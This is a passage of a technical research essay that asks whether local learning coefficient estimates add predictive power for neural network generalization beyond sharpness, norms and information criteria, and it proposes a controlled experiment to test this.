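Some LLC estimates require manual tuning. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, estimated the LLC at known critical points of a small model. With a badly chosen step size, the sampler could leave the critical point for a region of lower loss. To prevent this from distorting the estimates, they ran ten chains per point and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the point itself. They adjusted the step size by hand for each group of points with similar loss until most chains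 passed.

These checks use only the training loss, so they do not tune the LLC to match test performance, but they still leave researchers many settings to choose from. If a researcher tries 20 combinations of settings on a measure unrelated to the gap, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one reaches significance at the 5% level is 64%. In practice the attempts are correlated, so the chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%. Using separate step sizes for groups with different losses is also a problem when the LLC serves as a predictor, because the step size affects the estimate and can introduce information about the loss.

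### What a correlation does support

A correlation can justify using the measure to rank networks within the family the experiment covered. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with the same sampler settings throughout, a lower LLC estimate is a reasonable sign of a better learning rate or batch size. Jiang and colleagues warn against drawing wider conclusions from experiments that change only one or two hyperparameters.

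We can measure the value of such a ranking by how many held-out images we would need to rank the networks equally well. An error rate of 15% has a standard error of five percentage points when measured on 51 images, and two points when measured on about 320. The two "noisy oracles" in the study by Jiang and colleagues have these noise levels, and their overall τ was 0.438 and 0.714 respectively. The best measure, magnitude-aware sharpness, had a τ of 0.484, so it ranked the whole set of networks slightly better than a test on about 50 labelled images would have, and much worse than a test on 320. Nobody has published the corresponding number for the LLC.

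A correlation can also count against a theory that predicts the opposite sign. Networks with smaller gaps tended to be farther from their initialization, which Jiang and colleagues note is contrary to some theories. Similarly, if the better networks in the ResNet18 experiments had had higher LLCs at nearly zero training loss, it would have been hard to maintain that SGD generalizes by finding simpler solutions, as measured by the LLC. The results agreed with the LLC's prediction, but sharpness makes the same prediction, so they give no reason to prefer the LLC over sharpness.

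### Defining added predictive power

To find out whether the LLC is worth computing, we need to know how much it improves a prediction that already uses everything else. Let g be a network's generalization gap. Let f₀ be a prediction of g from the training loss, the hyperparameters and the existing measures, and let f₁ be a prediction that also uses the LLC estimate. We fit both on one set of networks and compare their errors on networks that neither has seen:

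Δ = 1 − E[(g − f₁)²] / E[(g − f₀)²]

Δ is the share of the remaining squared error that the LLC removes. It is 1 if adding the LLC makes the predictions perfect and 0 if adding it leaves the error unchanged. It can be negative because adding an uninformative variable usually makes predictions for new networks slightly worse.

A strong raw correlation is compatible with a Δ of zero. The following nine networks are invented and have the same training loss.

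| Learning rate | LLC estimates (three seeds) | Gaps (same seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 290, 300, 310 | 0.31, 0.28, 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 190, 200, 210 | 0.19, 0.22, 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 90, 100, 110 | 0.11, 0.08, 0.11 |

The correlation between LLC and gap over all nine networks is 0.98, and Kendall's τ is 0.75. But among networks with the same learning rate, the correlation is exactly zero. If we predict each network's gap as the average gap for its learning rate, the typical error is 0.014, and adding a linear term in the LLC does not reduce it. If the gaps in the first row had been 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31, with the same pattern in the other two rows, the raw correlation would have been almost the same, but adding the LLC term would have removed all the remaining error.

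The LLC can be relevant even when Δ is zero. Suppose the learning rate completely determines the LLC, and the LLC determines the gap. Once we know the learning rate, the LLC adds no information, so Δ is zero even though Jiang and colleagues' first graph is correct. We therefore also need to test whether the hyperparameters still help predict the gap once we know the LLC. Noise in the LLC estimate complicates this reverse test, because the hyperparameters can then help by compensating for the noise.

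Another way to distinguish the two graphs is to predict the effect of a hyperparameter that was constant in all the networks used for fitting. If none of those networks used dropout, knowing a new network's dropout rate doesn't help f₀ predict the gap, but a measure through which dropout affects the gap should still predict it.

### Sharpness and complexity together

Cheng and colleagues have published the closest thing to a template for such a test. Jiang and colleagues had found that removing the norm from their sharpness bounds made little difference, which cast doubt on whether a second factor was needed besides sharpness. Cheng and colleagues suspected that combining the two factors in a fixed formula had lost information, so they kept them separate.

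For each of twelve combinations of dataset, architecture and optimizer, between 48 and 60 networks were trained with different learning rates, batch sizes, weight decays and momentum values. Only those with a training loss of at most 0.01 were kept, which left 24 to 58 per combination.

Their main score is the Pareto contradiction rate, the share of wrong predictions among pairs that sharpness and complexity rank the same way.

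The table gives contradiction rates for networks trained with SGD. "Local" sharpness is the trace of the Hessian at the solution, adjusted for the size of each weight. "Finite-scale" sharpness is the average rise in loss after adding noise to each weight, with a standard deviation of half that weight's size.

| Networks | Local sharpness, parameter norm | Finite-scale sharpness, parameter norm | Finite-scale sharpness, function norm |
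|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 without batch normalization | 49.5% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| VGG13 without batch normalization | 61.0% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| WideResNet without batch normalization | 51.0% | 40.0% | 31.3% |
| Four sets pooled, CIFAR-10 | 65.6% | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| Six sets pooled, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 41.0% | 30.7% | 2.7% |

The scale of the noise makes a large difference. For ResNet18 without batch normalization, local sharpness with the parameter norm does no better than guessing, while finite-scale sharpness with the same norm is wrong for only 3.4% of the usable pairs.

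The function norm, which measures the size of the class scores, also holds up when Cheng and colleagues pool different architectures, but the parameter norm does not. The scale at which sharpness is measured still matters, though. For ResNet18 trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, the function norm has a contradiction rate of 44.1% with local sharpness and 3.6% with finite-scale sharpness.

The function norm may also succeed partly because Cheng and colleagues predict the gap in loss. Doubling all the scores doubles the function norm and nearly doubles the cross-entropy loss on confidently misclassified images, but leaves the test error unchanged. It would be useful to know how well the function norm predicts the gap in error.

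The contradiction rates are also low partly because they count only the pairs on which both measures agree. For ResNet18 without batch normalization, finite-scale sharpness alone gets 19.1% of all pairs wrong, and the function norm alone gets 16.2% wrong. Together with the contradiction rate of 1.5%, these figures imply that the two measures agree on only about two thirds of the pairs. If two measures had these error rates and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on just 4.4% of the pairs on which they agreed. A good part of the improvement therefore comes from leaving out the harder pairs, on which the measures disagree.

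The regressions are closer to a test of added predictive power. The function norm alone explains 72% of the variance in the gap for the same networks, and adding finite-scale sharpness raises this to 85%, which removes 46% of the remaining squared error. We need this kind of figure for the LLC, but Cheng and colleagues calculate theirs on the networks they used for fitting, and f₀ should also include the hyperparameters.

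None of the sixteen factor pairs works well for WideResNet without batch normalization, where the best has a contradiction rate of 27.7%. The function norm alone gets 29.1% of all pairs of networks wrong there, so adding a second factor hardly helps. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measurements would fix this or whether a third factor is missing. If the LLC contains information that sharpness and norms lack, these networks would be good ones to test it on.

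The pooled results don't show this failure. The last row of the table includes all 47 of these WideResNets, yet its contradiction rate with the function norm is only 2.7%. Pairs within that group make up about 4% of the pool, and most of the other pairs compare networks from different groups, which can be much easier to order. A good pooled score for the LLC could hide the same kind of failure.

### A limit estimated at a finite scale

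The effect of scale matters for the LLC because the LLC is defined in the limit of zero loss tolerance, while the sampler works at a finite distance from the solution. The formula for the estimate implies that the average rise in loss during sampling is the LLC estimate multiplied by (log n)/n, where n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples and an estimate of 1,000, the rise is about 0.22. If the network's training loss is 0.01, the sampler mostly visits weights whose loss is more than twenty times higher. At the temperature that Carroll and colleagues used, the same estimate would correspond to a rise about 150 times larger.

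The exact LLC does not measure curvature, so the poor results for local curvature do not directly apply to it. But these results suggest that the information about the generalization gap lies mainly at larger scales. If so, the exact LLC may not capture it either, and the estimated LLC could be the better predictor.

An estimate that owed its predictive power to its finite scale would still be useful as a predictor, but Watanabe's theorems would not explain its success, because they concern the exact coefficient. Lau and colleagues mention another measure, the learning capacity, which they regard as a version of the learning coefficient for finite n. A quantity defined at the scale where researchers measure it would avoid the mismatch between the theorems and the estimate.

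Researchers could look for the scale that predicts generalization best by estimating the LLC of the same networks at several temperatures. If predictions improved toward β* = 1/log n and stayed good for smaller perturbations, that would support the theory. If they were best at a much higher temperature, finite-scale sharpness would be the more natural explanation. Researchers would have to choose the scale using networks outside the final test, since picking the best of several scales afterwards would make any measure look better than it is.

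### Takeuchi's information criterion

Naganuma and colleagues tested a measure that is closer to the part of Watanabe's theory that concerns the gap. Takeuchi's information criterion, from 1976, estimates the gap of a regular model as

gap ≈ tr(H⁻¹C)/n

where H is the Hessian of the loss and C is the average outer product of the gradient with itself. For regular models this is the same as 2ν/n, so the criterion estimates ν, not λ. It is high when the gradient varies a lot between examples in directions where the loss is flat.

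They trained more than 5,000 networks in 15 combinations of architecture and dataset. Computing the exact criterion for ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10 would need about 200 terabytes of memory, so they used approximations for the larger networks. One is tr(C)/tr(F), where the Fisher matrix F replaces H. Some of its rank correlations with the gap are listed below.

| Networks | Weights per training example | Kendall's τ |
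|---|---|---|
| Two layers, reduced-size MNIST | 0.09 | −0.313 |
| Three layers, reduced-size MNIST | 0.02 | −0.440 |
| Three linear layers with skip connections, reduced-size MNIST | 0.02 | 0.795 |
| Six layers, MNIST | 2.5 | 0.708 |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.766 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.725 |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-100 | 123 | 0.855 |

The criterion tracked the gap well in all the CIFAR experiments, where τ ranged from 0.725 to 0.877, but failed for the small nonlinear networks. In the two-layer case, the approximation seems to have caused the failure, because the exact criterion had a τ of 0.380. In the three-layer case, the exact criterion also failed, with a τ of −0.427. On MNIST and CIFAR, the ratio of the matrices' traces correlated with the gap, but the individual traces did not.

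Naganuma and colleagues attribute the pattern to the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, in which a very wide network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights throughout training. They argue that such a network satisfies the conditions for a regular model. This is doubtful for ReLU networks, since rescaling a hidden unit leaves the function unchanged at any width, so the Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue. They use the number of weights per example to estimate how close a network is to the regime, but acknowledge that this isn't sufficient. The linear network in the table has a high τ with only 0.02 weights per example, and the small networks differ from the large ones in dataset and training as well as in size.

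The high correlations may have a simpler explanation, because Naganuma and colleagues calculated the criterion's gap term on validation data. C uses the true labels, while F uses labels drawn from the network's predicted probabilities. If a two-class network is always 99% confident and is right 99% of the time, the squared gradients with respect to its scores have the same average under both sets of labels. If it is right only 90% of the time, the average with the true labels is about ten times the average with the drawn labels. The ratio on validation data therefore measures overconfidence directly, and overconfident networks tend to have a large gap in loss. The criterion is also not a complexity measure when calculated this way.

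The networks also trained for a fixed number of steps instead of to a fixed loss. For ResNet-8, the search allowed learning rates from 0.000001 to 10. At the lowest rate, a network barely learns, so it has almost no generalization gap and little overconfidence. Including such networks makes a correlation easier to obtain. None of the networks used batch normalization or data augmentation.

A later benchmark gives another reason for caution. According to Naganuma and colleagues, Nakai and colleagues (2026) compared more than 40 measures over 10,000 hyperparameter configurations. Measures based on information criteria often had almost no predictive power on test data from the training distribution, though they could be highly predictive on data from a different distribution.

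For singular models, Naganuma and colleagues consider Watanabe's WAIC more appropriate in theory but too computationally demanding for large networks. They cite Okuno and Yano, who approximate WAIC's functional variance V by Langevin sampling, which LLC estimates also use. Naganuma and colleagues leave a comparison with the LLC to future work, and that comparison should also include V.

### An experiment that would settle the question

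A convincing test needs many networks that differ in several settings at once. One possible design uses 800 random combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum, optimizer, depth and width, half on CIFAR-10 and half on CIFAR-100, and trains each with five seeds, for 4,000 networks in total. Some should be WideResNets without batch normalization. Two networks that differ only in seed have identical hyperparameters, so no hyperparameter can be a common cause of differences in their LLC and generalization. These differences will often be too small to rank reliably, but there are 8,000 such pairs, and a weak relationship should show up in the average.

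Every network should train until its loss on the full training set is within a narrow band around 0.01, and the analysis should include any remaining difference in loss. The sampler should use the same loss function for every network. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) does this to compare agents trained with different hyperparameters, which works because those hyperparameters do not change where the minima of the loss are. Weight decay moves the minimum, so networks trained with it belong in a separate analysis.

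Networks that stop training at a loss of 0.01 are not exactly at a minimum, and the sampler may find a lower loss nearby. Cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, so with 50,000 examples this can lower the LLC estimate by at most about 46. If two networks' estimates differ by less than that, the difference should be given little weight.

The researchers should choose the sampler settings on a separate group of pilot networks, using only the training loss, and publish them before calculating any test results. To check for unstable chains, they can record the probability that an exact sampler would accept each step. In Furman and Lau's experiments on deep linear networks, a group of unusually low values indicated unstable chains. The 5% rule of Chen, Lau and colleagues could detect chains that have left the solution. The researchers should also report failed chains, because these are probably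 more common in networks with steep losses, and dropping those networks could bias the result.

For a tenth of the networks, the researchers should repeat the estimates with a smaller step size, longer chains and several values of γ and β. If their ranking by estimated LLC changes substantially, the estimate is not yet a well-defined measure for this purpose. Rescaling the layers of some networks without changing their function would test the estimate's stability the way Zhang and Louis tested the older measures.

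The comparison should include training loss, hyperparameters, margin, parameter norm, path norm, function norm, finite-scale and worst-case sharpness, and V/n. Finite-scale sharpness is the most important because the LLC estimate closely resembles it. The comparison should also include a small validation set, to show how many labelled images are needed to predict generalization as well as each measure does.

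The main result would be Δ, calculated separately for new seeds, hyperparameter values absent from the fitting set, new architectures and a new dataset. The lowest of these values matters most, for the same reason that Dziugaite and colleagues preferred the robust sign-error to an average. The uncertainty estimate has to come from resampling whole combinations of settings, because pairs of networks are not independent, and 24 networks already form 276 pairs.

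If Δ stayed clearly positive in every split, the LLC would add predictive power. If Δ fell to zero only after we included finite-scale sharpness, the LLC estimate would be a compute-intensive way to measure sharpness. If V/n made the LLC redundant, we would expect that from Watanabe's formulas.

Each network would need 30,000 training steps and four sampling chains of 10,000 steps each, so sampling would take more than half of the computation. At the speed of Lau and colleagues' ResNet18 runs, these 70,000 steps would take about two hours on a single graphics processor, and 4,000 networks would take about 8,000 hours. Running six alternative sampler settings on a tenth of the networks would add about a third to that total. Carroll and colleagues report that sampling for their small transformers took around one hour per training run on a TPU, Google's machine-learning chip.

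This design only makes sense for networks trained on the same examples many times. When a language model is trained on each text only once, the loss on each batch is computed before the model learns from it, so the training loss estimates the test loss and the gap between them is close to zero. Only the test loss is left to predict, and the LLC would have to predict it better than the loss curve, which training produces without extra computation.
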